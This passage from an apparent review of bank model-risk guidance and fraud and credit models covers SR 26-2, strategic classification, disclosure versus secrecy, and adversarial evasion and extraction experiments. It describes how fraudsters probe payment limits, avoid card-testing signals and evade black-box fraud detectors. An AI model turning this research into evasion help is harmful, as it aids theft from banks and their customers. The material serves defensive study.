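The SR 11-7 guidance also did not keep machine learning out of fraud detection. Participants in interviews for a March 2024 US Treasury report said that a wide range of financial institutions had used AI tools to detect fraud for more than a decade. SR 11-7 was in force for that whole period. These accounts do not show how often the institutions updated their models.

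### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced both documents with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the changes to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's model risk handbook and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

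The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is much more permissive.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them are excluded |
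| Validation before first use | Expected, with an exception for cases such as scarce data | Usual, with an exception for cases such as an urgent business need |
| Regular review | At least once a year | As often as suits the model and how much it changes |
| Evidence that the design is sound | Documented support for all choices | Theory for some models; interpretability measures or comparison with other models for others |
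| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

The exception for urgent need is the most useful one for fraud teams. It lets a bank release a model before validating it if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as closer monitoring or limits on use. A sudden wave of fraud would seem to qualify.

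The agencies say little about models that are hard to explain. They write that examining a model's theory may be important in some cases, but that interpretability measures or "benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. Since they offer these as alternatives, a bank could apparently defend such a model by showing that it performs well against another, without explaining how it works. SR 26-2 does not affect a lender's duty to give a refused applicant accurate reasons, because that duty comes from Regulation B.

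SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. But a footnote adds that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. *Bank Director*, a trade magazine, concluded that little had changed and that an examiner would still regard periodic validation as sound banking practice. The director of a model validation consortium at ProSight, an industry association, expected banks to make measured, targeted updates to their procedures. If both are right, banks may keep most of the old delays by choice.

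Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to work out suitable controls. Conventional machine learning remains covered, so the guidance applies to a tree ensemble that scores payments but not to a chatbot that investigates alerts. American Banker, a trade newspaper, published the criticism that this leaves bankers to sort out the hardest questions themselves. In April, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask the public about banks' use of AI, and in July the consultancy CRA (2026) still described this request as planned.

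The 2026 change could provide better evidence than the letters. A researcher could record how long banks took to release a model change before and after April 2026, and compare banks far above the $30 billion line with those below it. If explainability work causes much of the delay, release times should fall most for complex models at banks that stopped documenting every choice. None of the sources above makes this comparison, so the size of the delay remains unmeasured. Even a good comparison might show no effect if banks keep their old procedures. It would also have to account for rule changes at smaller banks, since the OCC told community banks in 2025 that they need not validate models every year.

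### Changing a system without retraining its model

A bank can respond to new fraud tactics without deploying a new black-box model. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this at eBay in *Patching the Blind Spots*. They left a fraud model unchanged and added readable rules that raise or lower its scores. To find the rules, they gave three language models a summary of the fraud model's trees and of the variables it underused, and asked how a thief could get past the fraud model. They kept a rule only if the payments it matched in recent data were fraudulent more often than average.

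One of these rules flags a payment when there have been many failed payments to the same address in the past 14 days and the buyer belongs to certain segments. In the recent data, fraud was about 72 times as common among the payments it matched as among payments in general.

Each rule has a lift, which is how much more common fraud is among the payments it matches than among others with similar scores. When a rule matches, the lift multiplies the odds:

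new odds = old odds × lift of each rule that matches

Here the odds come from the payment's rank. If the fraud model rates a payment as riskier than 98% of others, its odds are 0.98/0.02, or 49. A rule with a lift of 3 triples them to 147, which corresponds to a rank of 99.3%. Qu and colleagues average the result over 25 sets of rules and convert it back to the original scale, so the existing cut-off still works. Switching the rules off restores the old scores exactly.

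They compared this with retraining, using payments from January to March 2026 that the platform had approved regardless of score. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from the unchanged model. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| Change | Frauds caught, at the same precision | Precision, at the same share of frauds caught |
|---|---|---|
| Add readable rules | +2.3 | +1.6 |
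| One cautious round of extra training | −7.7 | −2.9 |
| 100 rounds of extra training | −46.4 | −34.8 |
| Retrain from scratch with the newer data | −46.4 | −41.7 |

The figure is −46.4 because the retrained models never reached the old model's precision, so Qu and colleagues counted them as catching nothing at that level. They attribute this to the training data. The platform's filters block many risky payments before they reach the model, so the model trains only on approved payments, and more training makes it fit that unusual sample more closely.

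This result also supports validating models before release. A bank in a hurry could have released one of the retrained models and made its fraud detection much worse. Comparing the old and new versions, as SR 11-7 called for, would have revealed the problem, provided the bank used payments that the filters had not selected.

In another test, Qu and colleagues fitted rules to an older production model using data from February 2026 and left them unchanged until September. The rules raised precision at the same share of frauds caught in all seven months, by 5.6 points overall, and the gain was statistically significant in five of them. With a less strict cut-off, the gain disappeared. On the Bank Account Fraud benchmark, where the training data were not biased in this way, the rules made almost no difference, and full retraining improved precision slightly more.

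The rules could not replace the black box because, used alone, they caught a share of frauds about 25 points lower than the unchanged model did at the same precision. This fits the finding that interpretable models catch fewer frauds than boosted trees. Each rule is readable, but the combined effect of 25 sets of rules on a score is hard to follow.

All of these tests used past data and nobody has deployed the rules, so we don't know how quickly thieves would learn to avoid them. Qu and colleagues did not compare the language models with ordinary software for finding rules, or test retraining that corrects for the bias. Their work shows that readable changes can help when retraining fails, but not that these changes pass validation faster. Under SR 26-2, a rule that an analyst writes from experience is probably not a model, but rules with statistically estimated lifts probably still are.

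Amazon has gone further and automated the changes. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that uses logistic regression to combine the risk scores of several fraud detectors into one. The system trains in minutes, and it adjusts the weight it gives each detector whenever Amazon learns whether an order was fraudulent. It can gradually reduce the influence of old orders, and it gives more weight to orders close to the cut-off, because thieves who probe the system tend to end up placing orders that score just below it.

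The system then decides which orders to send to human investigators, using a formula that anyone can check. An order passes if its risk of fraud is below:

(c + f + vm) / (vd + vm + f)

Here v is the price, c the cost of an investigation, f the cost of annoying an honest customer, m the profit margin and d the share of the price lost to a fraud. If c is $5, f is $20, m is 10% and d is 90%, Amazon should investigate a $50 order when the risk of fraud is above 43% and a $500 order when it is above 14%. Amazon also prepares settings in advance for different numbers of investigators, so it can switch between them without retraining.

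FraudFox shows that the part of a system that changes most often can be interpretable, even if the detectors beneath it are not. But Butler and colleagues give little evidence of how much it helps. They report a visible fall in losses, but only in a chart, with no figures in the text. They tested adaptation only on synthetic data, in which a good detector became useless and a useless one became good. The system recovered, and it recovered faster when it forgot old orders.

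The bank guidance does not apply to Amazon's fraud checks because Amazon is a retailer. A bank that copied Amazon's system could not sensibly ask validators to approve each new set of weights. It would have to validate the updating method once and then monitor the results, which the 2026 guidance seems to allow more readily than the 2011 version did.

### Computing explanations for live payments

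Explanations can also slow down individual decisions. In Wang's prototype for checking company payments, the fraud model took 1.2 milliseconds to score a payment, and SHAP took another 18.5 milliseconds to identify the five most influential variables. Scoring and explaining every payment would take about 16 times as much computing time as scoring alone. If a bank flagged 1% of payments and explained only those, average computing time per payment would rise by about 15%.

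A customer at a till would not notice an 18.5-millisecond delay, and the bank can approve or block the payment first and compute the explanation for the analyst afterwards. The delay is also tiny compared with the months of parallel running that bankers described. An additive model needs almost no extra computation to explain a decision, because scoring a payment already produces each variable's contribution.

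## When knowing the rule helps people cheat it

Only a bank's analysts see the explanations it computes for them, but refusal notices and European explanations go to the people the model scores, who can use them to become better risks or just to look like better risks. Whether merely looking like a better risk spoils the model's predictions depends less on how much people know than on which inputs they can change easily, and on whether some people can change them more easily than others.

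### A game between a lender and its applicants

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of prediction when people change their data in response to the rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set out its standard model in *Strategic Classification*. They start from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads, and the number would stop predicting how well a child does.

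In the model, the lender publishes a rule, and then each applicant decides whether to change her data. She changes it only if approval is worth more to her than the cost of the change. The lender knows this and can allow for it when choosing the rule.

Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 600, and applicants will fake up to 20 points to get approved. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 600, everyone with a true score of 580 or more gets a loan. If it publishes 620, only people with true scores of 600 or more get loans, as the lender intended, but those below 620 have to waste effort faking points to get loans they already deserved.

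Hardt and colleagues proved that a lender can quickly learn a nearly optimal rule of this kind if the costs of gaming have a simple form. When the costs can take any form, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists.

### How far people move

Many lenders also use the score to set the interest rate, so applicants want a higher score even if they are sure of approval. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, worked out how far people move when the score is a weighted sum and the cost of gaming rises with the square of the change. If an input has weight β and cost C, a person who changes it by d gains:

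βd − ½Cd²

An extra unit of change adds β to her score and costs her Cd, so she stops when the two are equal, at d = β/C. With several inputs, β becomes a list of weights and C a matrix, which also records whether changing one input makes another easier to change. Someone whose data would otherwise be x moves to:

x + C⁻¹β

Suppose a credit score uses the unused share of an applicant's card limits and the length of her credit history. She can open cards she doesn't need, which raises the unused share without reducing her debts, but she can do very little to lengthen her credit history.

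| Input | Weight | Cost | Change | Added to score | Effort spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused share of card limits | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Length of credit history | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Her score rises by 1.65. If raising a score takes the same effort for everyone, all scores rise by 1.65, and the lender can subtract that amount and predict as well as before. The applicants are worse off, because each has spent effort worth 0.825 to end up where she started, and anyone who doesn't make the effort falls behind.

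### When some people game better than others

The lender loses information when gaming the score costs some borrowers less than others and the lender cannot see which ones. Suppose Ana's true score is 5 and Ben's is 4, and gaming costs Ben half as much. Ana's score rises by 1.65 to 6.65, and Ben's rises by 3.3 to 7.3. The lender now ranks Ben as the safer borrower, and subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct the ranking.

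Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied what a lender should do about this. A heavier weight on an input makes people game it more, which makes it less informative. In their worked example, people's true scores and their gaming abilities vary equally and are unrelated. If the lender puts weight β on the score it sees and corrects for the average amount of gaming, its average squared error is:

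(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from using too little of the signal, and the second is the noise that gaming adds.

| Lender's policy | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust the data as if nobody gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Choose the weight with the lowest error | 0.59 | 0.29 |

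A lender that takes no account of gaming does no better here than one that ignores the data. Re-estimating the weight fixes most of the problem, and a slightly lower weight does better still because it gives people less reason to game. But at a weight of 0.59, a regression on the resulting data would give 0.74, so the lender has to keep using a weight below its own estimate. Frankel and Kartik point out that this would put a bank with many rivals at a disadvantage. The advice suits an organisation whose rule people specifically try to satisfy, such as a dominant credit bureau.

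A lender that uses several inputs should put less weight on those that people can easily change. For example, Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should rely relatively more on the length of a credit history and less on the share of available credit in use, if the history is harder to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues built a method that estimates how hard each input is to change and sets the weights accordingly.

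Their simulations also show a weakness in the usual defence, which is to keep the rule secret and retrain it often. In one simulation, an ordinary regression had an error of 0.27 on data that nobody had gamed and 3,961 after people responded to it. Retraining on all the accumulated data reduced the error to 626, then to 8.4, and after a thousand rounds to 1.96. The method that anticipated gaming had an error of 1.94 from the start, or 10.8 when the researchers gave it badly wrong estimates of the costs of gaming. When retrained only on the latest data, the regression never settled and kept switching between a high and a low weight on the easily gamed input. Björkegren and colleagues chose this case to show how standard methods can fail, so the sizes of the errors mean little, but it shows that a bank can update its model quickly and still be correcting only for the last round of gaming.

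Gaming can improve predictions if the people who find it easiest are also the best risks. For example, the applicants who tidy up their credit files may be the organised ones who pay on time. Frankel and Kartik show that if a lender cares enough about this ability to game, it should put more weight on the gamed data than re-estimation would suggest.

The cost of transparency is how much performance a rule loses when the people it scores are told the rule. Björkegren and colleagues measured it in a field experiment in Kenya.

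### When secrecy makes the lender's errors worse

Most lenders' rules are partly known. Applicants tell each other their results, and campaigners in Germany asked the public to donate their data so that they could reconstruct SCHUFA's secret credit score. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when applicants have to guess the rule from other people's results. It defines the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the same rule is public.

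In the earlier example, the lender sets its cut-off at 620 because it expects qualified applicants to fake up to 20 points. Suppose it keeps the cut-off secret and applicants guess.

| Applicants' belief about the cut-off | What applicants between 600 and 619 do | Qualified applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 620 (correct) | All raise their scores to 620 | None |
| 619 | All stop at 619 | Everyone from 600 to 619 |
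| 625 | Those at 605 or more aim for 625; the rest give up | Everyone from 600 to 604 |

A guess that is one point too low ruins the chances of the whole group, because everyone who games the rule aims for the same spot just above the supposed cut-off. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decisions change in this way the enlargement set. They prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever:

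share of people in the enlargement set > 2 × error rate of the published rule

Secrecy can correct only mistakes the published rule makes. If the published rule is wrong about 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the decision for 12%, at most 5 of those 12 percentage points are corrections. At least 7 are new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

They then simulated gaming on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. Each simulated applicant saw some past decisions, inferred the rule and changed her data accordingly. When applicants saw few past decisions, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the published rule would have approved. Even when applicants saw 4,096 decisions, secrecy lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Secrecy hurts people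 with few friends on the platform most, because they have fewer decisions to learn from.

These results apply only to a lender that designs its rule for fully informed gaming but keeps the rule secret. When published, the specially designed rule was about as accurate as an ordinary rule that nobody gamed, so publication only recovered the lost accuracy. A lender whose secrecy did stop gaming could use the ordinary rule and lose no accuracy. Ghalme and colleagues also show that secrecy can increase accuracy (a negative "price of opacity"), and that a lender can avoid the loss from secrecy if it can predict how applicants will guess the rule. Their applicants were simulated, and the "correct" decisions came from the platform's own risk scores, so the 4 to 9 points don't measure bad loans.

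### When publication makes people better risks

In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) make a different case for disclosure, in which a rule's predictions can improve because people themselves improve. In their example, an employer wants talented workers and can see two things about each applicant. One is education, which makes anyone more productive and which talented people acquire more easily. The other is a trait that is more common among the talented but has no effect on the work, such as wearing glasses. Anyone can fake this trait with almost no effort once they know it counts.

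The following numbers fit their model. There are 100 applicants, half of them talented, and the wage is 10. A talented worker produces 16 and an untalented one produces nothing. A course adds 4 to either worker's output, and it costs talented people 5 and untalented people 12.

| | Rule secret | Rule public |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the trait | 40 talented, 10 others | Everyone |
| Who takes the course | Nobody | The 50 talented |
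| Whom the employer hires | 40 talented, 10 others | The 50 talented |
| Employer's profit | 140 | 500 |
| Average gain for a talented applicant | 8 | 5 |
| Average gain for another applicant | 2 | 0 |

While the rule is secret, most of the talented applicants get hired because of the trait, so the course isn't worth taking. Publishing the rule makes the trait useless, and they have to take the course to prove themselves. The employer does much better and the applicants do worse, as Wang and colleagues found in most of the cases where the firm prefers publication.

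The result depends on the cost of the course. If it were low enough for untalented people too, everyone might take the course, and the employer would then gain only if the course raised output enough to make up for hiring untalented people. Publishing the rule never helps the employer, and usually hurts, when it doesn't change who takes the course. A lender would therefore benefit only if publishing its rule led applicants to do something that makes repayment more likely, such as saving a larger deposit, and if safer borrowers found that easier than riskier ones did.

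### Telling people part of the rule

A lender can also reveal only part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models applicants who share a belief about which rules the lender might be using. The lender can truthfully tell them that it isn't using some of those rules, for example by naming its most important inputs or saying that it ignores collateral. American refusal notices similarly list the main factors but not their weights.

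Suppose again that the lender wants everyone with a true score of 600 or more, and that applicants will fake up to 20 points for certain approval, and so up to 10 for a 50% chance. The actual cut-off is 610, but applicants initially think 610, 650, 690 and 730 are equally likely.

| What the lender says | Chance that 610 is enough | Points worth faking | Lowest true score approved |
|---|---|---|---|
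| "The cut-off is 610" | 100% | 20 | 590 |
| "The cut-off is 610 or 650" | 50% | 10 | 600 |
| Nothing | 25% | 5 | 605 |

The partial answer encourages qualified applicants to make the small effort they need and leaves unqualified ones too unsure to make the larger effort required of them. The lender could get the same approvals by publishing a cut-off of 620, but then more qualified applicants would have to fake, and to a greater extent.

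Cohen and colleagues show that revealing only part of a decision rule can lead to more accurate decisions than publishing the best rule in full. In their smallest example, two-thirds of applicants are qualified, and the best published rule is right about only those two-thirds because all the others fake their way in. If the lender reveals only that it is using one of two rules, nobody finds faking worthwhile and every decision is correct. But revealing nothing would work equally well here, so the example supports full secrecy as much as partial release.

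The larger difficulty is that the lender must know what applicants already believe. Cohen and colleagues also prove that finding the best information to release is NP-hard if those beliefs can take any form. Nobody designed refusal notices using this calculation, so the theory shows only that partial disclosure need not be worse than secrecy.

### Which inputs people can game

Lawyers have asked how often the conditions for gaming hold in practice. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argued that they seldom do, even when firms disclose a lot. In a later article they list four conditions, all of which must hold:

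1. The inputs are an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves the score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

Their conditions separate some familiar inputs quite well.

| Input | Can the person change it cheaply? | Does the real risk stay the same? | Gameable? |
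|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in past years | No | – | No |
| Total debt | Not usually | No, paying it off lowers the risk | No |
| Number of open cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of a card payment | Yes | Yes, a smaller theft is still a theft | Yes |

The later article, Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), claims that firms and public agencies have reasons to exaggerate the risk of gaming. Society relies on them to decide well but cannot easily see how much effort they make. Disclosure might reveal careless or biased decisions, which would embarrass the firm while mostly benefiting others. A firm that wants to hide a bad model would not admit it, so it has reason to cite gaming instead. Cofone and Strandburg mention New York City's school admissions lottery, where officials justified secrecy partly by citing gaming, although the outcome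 depends partly on random numbers that parents cannot change.

The paper argues from incentives and does not measure how often firms exaggerate. To test the claim, it proposes that authorities require firms to report their false positive and false negative rates for each social group. These rates would not help anyone cheat. A firm with large differences between groups would have to justify them or disclose more.

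Lenders would struggle to produce such a report because they don't know which refused applicants would have repaid. They could estimate this, for instance by reviewing a sample of refusals more thoroughly. A bank can check its fraud model more easily because it can ask the customer whether a blocked payment was genuine.

Cofone and Strandburg also argue that accurate rules are rarely gameable. A charity could look for committed staff by asking for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week. Few uncommitted people would do that to get a job, so the rule is accurate and hard to fake. A rule asking for a single ten-hour stint would be inaccurate and easy to fake. The argument is convincing for a rule with one or two meaningful inputs, but less so for a model that gets its accuracy from hundreds of incidental correlations, each of which could be like the glasses in the hiring example.

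### The case for secrecy in fraud detection

Cofone and Strandburg make an exception for an accurate rule when cheats can change how well the rule's evidence indicates the truth. If only members of a gang use a certain hideout, seeing someone enter it is strong evidence that he is a member. Once the gang learns that the police are watching, it can make that evidence worthless by moving or by inviting outsiders to parties there.

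Many signals of payment fraud are like the hideout. Suppose thieves often test stolen cards with several small payments before making a large one. This pattern may be a very accurate signal until thieves learn that the bank looks for it, but they can then easily avoid it, so it meets all four conditions for gaming.

The arguments for disclosure also fail for thieves. Thieves cannot become better risks, so they have no equivalent of the course in the hiring example, and Wang and colleagues' results then imply that publishing the fraud model cannot help the bank. The price of opacity arises because qualified applicants try to satisfy a rule and miss, but honest cardholders mostly aren't trying to satisfy the fraud model.

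For the same reason, a bank cannot fix a published rule by making it stricter, although the lender could by raising its cut-off to 620. Qualified borrowers raised their scores to meet the new cut-off, but a customer buying a television will not spend less on it to stay under the bank's limit. Suppose 20 thieves each want to spend €800 on a stolen card, and the bank blocks payments above a limit. Of 1,000 honest payments, a €500 limit would block 30 and a €200 limit would block 120.

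| Limit | Do thieves know it? | Amount stolen | Honest payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | No | €0 | 30 |
| €500 | Yes | €10,000 | 30 |
| €200 | Yes | €4,000 | 120 |

The published rule still limits what each thief can take in one payment, but the bank can reduce theft further only by blocking more honest customers.

Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution", since rules leak and outsiders can often learn them from the decisions. A thief can find a bank's €500 limit in a few tries. Some signals are harder to fake because the crime depends on them. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and assumed that spammers would be reluctant to remove links to malware because a message without the link is pointless. Their method beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and a rough guess at how hard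 it would be for spammers to change their messages. Similarly, a thief who orders goods needs them delivered somewhere he can collect them. If a bank put more weight on such signals, as Frankel and Kartik recommend, it would lose less if the rule became known.

The risk of gaming also justifies secrecy only toward the people a model scores. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that a firm with a real gaming problem could disclose the sensitive parts to an auditor or regulator instead. A bank could refuse to tell a customer which signal led it to block his payment and still have to show supervisors how the model works. The AI Act's exclusion for fraud detection goes further than the risk of gaming justifies, because it also frees developers from making the output interpretable to the bank, even though doing so would reveal nothing to thieves.

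## Attack experiments: are simple models easier to beat?

Banks may hesitate to use a scorecard or a short rule list because they expect cheats to beat it more easily than a black box. Attackers who know a simple model may find it easier to evade, which means altering a bad case until the model passes it. Those who don't know the model may find it easier to rebuild from its answers, which researchers call model extraction. Explanations given with the answers may speed up the rebuilding. Experiments give little support to the claim about evasion. They support the claim about explanations, but also point to a partial remedy.

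### Evading a model the attacker knows

In principle, short rule lists are easy to evade. The first rule that fits a case decides it, so if that rule approves anyone who meets two conditions, a cheat only has to fake those two. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that changing a few yes-or-no inputs per case is enough to seriously damage such a list's performance, unless one outcome is much rarer than the other. If each rule tests a single condition, one change per case is enough.

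This theorem counts changes without considering how hard they are to make, and some inputs, such as past missed payments, are very hard to fake. It also doesn't compare rule lists with black boxes. An attacker with a copy of a tree ensemble can't find the best change by reading the model, but can use a computer to search for it.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) attacked a logistic regression and two black-box models, using the same level of knowledge about each model. They used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and altered only data that an applicant might misstate, such as income and existing debts. The table shows the range of results from three attacks with full access to the model.

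| Model | AUC, honest data | AUC, attacked | Defaulters caught, honest data | Defaulters caught, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862–0.870 | 75.8% | 56.2–65.0% |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.872–0.878 | 77.3% | 69.7–75.1% |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.856–0.868 | 75.9% | 50.5–65.6% |

The neural network held up best against the attacks, but the transformer (the type of network used in chatbots) did worse than logistic regression against the most damaging one, so complexity alone did not reliably protect a model. The AUCs are suspiciously high, since Schwartz and colleagues got only about 0.67 on Lending Club loans. The dataset probably contains information that makes defaults unrealistically easy to predict.

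Niewzwaag and colleagues also tried including attacked loans in the training data as a defence. Against two of the attacks, this raised the AUC of logistic regression to about 0.947, higher than on honest data. That result would not hold for real cheating, because these attacks shifted the data by a fixed amount, which the model learned to recognise. The third attack makes the smallest change that flips a decision, so it is harder to recognise. Training against it raised the AUC from 0.870 to 0.904, which is more convincing, and lowered the AUC on honest data by only 0.003.

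An Aalborg University student project, *Security and robustness of automated credit decision algorithms*, found that XGBoost predicted better than logistic regression but was significantly less robust. Retraining on attacked data reduced the weakness without removing it.

In fraud detection, two equally accurate black boxes can differ greatly in how easy they are to evade. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) simulated a thief who doesn't know the model and learns only from which payments get through. They tested this attack on a random forest and a neural network that caught almost the same share of ordinary frauds, about 82% on synthetic payments and 90% on real ones. The table shows how many of the thief's first 300 frauds succeeded.

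| Payments | What the thief controls | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Every variable | 15% | 72% |
| Synthetic | Everything except the card's and shop's histories | 24% | 80% |
| Real | Every variable | 87% | 87% |
| Real | A quarter of the variables | 46% | 88% |

Neither model is interpretable, so these results don't show how a scorecard would do. They do show that a bank can't judge robustness from accuracy, or assume that a model is safe because nobody can read it.

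Black-box models can also use data that scorecards usually ignore, which gives cheats more inputs to manipulate. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, studied models that use borrowers' written descriptions of their loans. Small wording changes that preserved the meaning could substantially alter the models' output.

The choice of inputs may matter more than the choice of model. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) compared linear models and tree ensembles at detecting fraudulent websites and found that the typical minimum effort needed to evade detection was the same for all of them. Successful evasions relied mostly on a few influential variables that were easy to change. When the researchers used fewer variables and set stricter limits on changing them, 17–19% of cases could no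 longer evade the ensembles, but every case could still evade logistic regression. Complexity helped a little, but only once the easy changes were ruled out. This fits the theory of gaming, in which how far people change each input depends on how hard it is to change.

### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

Keeping a model secret protects it less if attackers can practise on a model of their own. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested this on the same European card payments that Fazel and colleagues used. Their attack cut the share of frauds that a logistic regression caught from 92% to 56%. They then tested 36 of the altered frauds on a random forest they had not used to design the attack, and it missed 34.

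This is a small sample, and the attack was unrealistic. It shifted all 30 variables at once, including the 28 abstract ones, such as "V14", which a thief can't choose the way he chooses the amount of a payment. A fair test also needs to compare the attack with random changes of the same size, which Fok and colleagues don't report. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) made this comparison on network-traffic data and found that random changes fooled one of the models almost as often as the designed attack did, so that model was simply unstable.

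Other evidence suggests that attacks transfer unpredictably between models. *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026) studied systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Attacks developed against XGBoost fooled a neural network at least 96.8% of the time. Attacks developed against that network fooled XGBoost 65% of the time, but attacks developed against a different neural network fooled it only 0.4% of the time. Nobody seems to have run a similar comparison on financial data with interpretable models as both source and target.

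Hsu and colleagues propose to exploit this unevenness. Because of the Rashomon effect, a bank could keep several equally good models in reserve and switch when thieves learn to beat the one in use. Switching wouldn't require retraining, which could save time during a new wave of fraud. The defence suits interpretable models because analysts can read the candidates and pick one that doesn't rely on the inputs the thieves are faking. But it works only if the reserve models rely on different inputs.

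### What applicants can do with partial knowledge

Applicants rarely have a copy of the model, so it matters how much accuracy each kind of model loses when applicants have only partial information. Blanka Visy simulated this in her 2025 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Strategic classification: the impact of user information and non-linear classification models*, using the Prosper loan requests from the study by Ghalme and colleagues. She assumed that changing the data never makes anyone a better risk. Some applicants knew the whole model, some saw a LIME explanation of their own result, and the rest saw only other people's results, from which they either estimated the rule or copied the average approved applicant. The table shows each model's accuracy.

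| Applicants' information | Linear model | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 82.4% | 83.6% | 81.8% |
| Whole model | 63.6% | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| LIME explanation | 82.2% | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| Others' results, estimating the rule | 80.0% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| Others' results, copying the approved | 72.8% | 70.8% | 69.2% |

When applicants had full access to the models, the linear model lost the least accuracy. The random forest approved 89% of applicants, compared with 76% for the linear model, and its applicants spent about half as much on each change. A complex decision boundary can have many gaps close to an applicant's real data, and an applicant with full access can find the nearest one.

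LIME explanations barely helped people game any of the models. Many applicants made the suggested changes, but these often didn't change the decision. That is good for the lender but bad for an honest applicant who wants to know what to improve.

Visy also tested an invented dataset with a curved boundary between good and bad risks. In one case, where applicants estimated the rule from other people's results, the linear model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, compared with 72–74% for the more complex models. Her applicants always estimated a straight-line rule, so they guessed the linear model well and the others badly. A simple model might therefore be easier to game when people have to guess its rule, even if it is harder to game when they know the rule.

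These results come from simulated people, with only 500 test cases for the loans. Visy's software didn't always find an applicant's best change, and in 9.4% of the random forest cases with full information it found no change at all, so the forest may be even easier to game than the table shows. Her assumption about how much applicants would spend mattered more than the type of model. Under full information, the neural network's accuracy was 81.2% when applicants would spend almost nothing and 42.4% when they would spend almost anything.

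### Rebuilding a model from its answers

Simple models should be easier to copy exactly, because there are fewer of them. Suppose an attacker knows that a lender refuses anyone who fits one secret rule combining up to three conditions from a list of 50. There are 20,875 such rules. Each answer, "approved" or "refused", can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so the attacker needs at least 15 answers. If the lender uses five such rules, the attacker needs at least 65. A large tree ensemble can take so many more forms that the minimum runs into the thousands.

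However, a cheat or a rival lender doesn't need an exact copy. If a short rule list predicts nearly as well as a black box, as it sometimes does on credit data, an attacker may be able to imitate the black box with such a list. The counting argument therefore doesn't show that black boxes are much harder to copy well enough. A proper test would compare how many queries it takes to reach the same level of agreement with an interpretable model and with an equally accurate black box.

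One clear advantage of a simple model is that its small size limits how much information it can hold about the people whose data trained it. Hsu and colleagues prove that the information a decision tree can reveal about its training data grows at most roughly in proportion to its number of branches. Publishing a short tree would therefore expose less about a lender's past borrowers than publishing a large one. Publishing many equally good trees undoes some of this protection. In a test on American criminal records, attackers reconstructed the data more accurately when they saw a more varied collection of trees. A bank with models in reserve should therefore keep them private.

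### True explanations that reveal little

Explanations make models easier to copy because the reason for one refusal can reveal the outcome for many other applicants. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) try to limit this copying in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. They worry that lenders will otherwise choose black boxes, because a rival could quickly copy an interpretable model from its honest explanations.

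Their method applies to models made of rules, where an applicant is refused if she fits any of them. Many additive scorecards can be converted into this form. Suppose one rule refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. If the lender gives the obvious explanation, "income below 5,000", an attacker learns the outcome for everyone with an income that low. The lender could instead say "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". This is still true, since the model refuses everyone who fits that description, but it covers far fewer people. If 100 people in the lender's file have incomes below 5,000 and eight of them are 20 or under, the attacker learns the outcome for eight people instead of 100.

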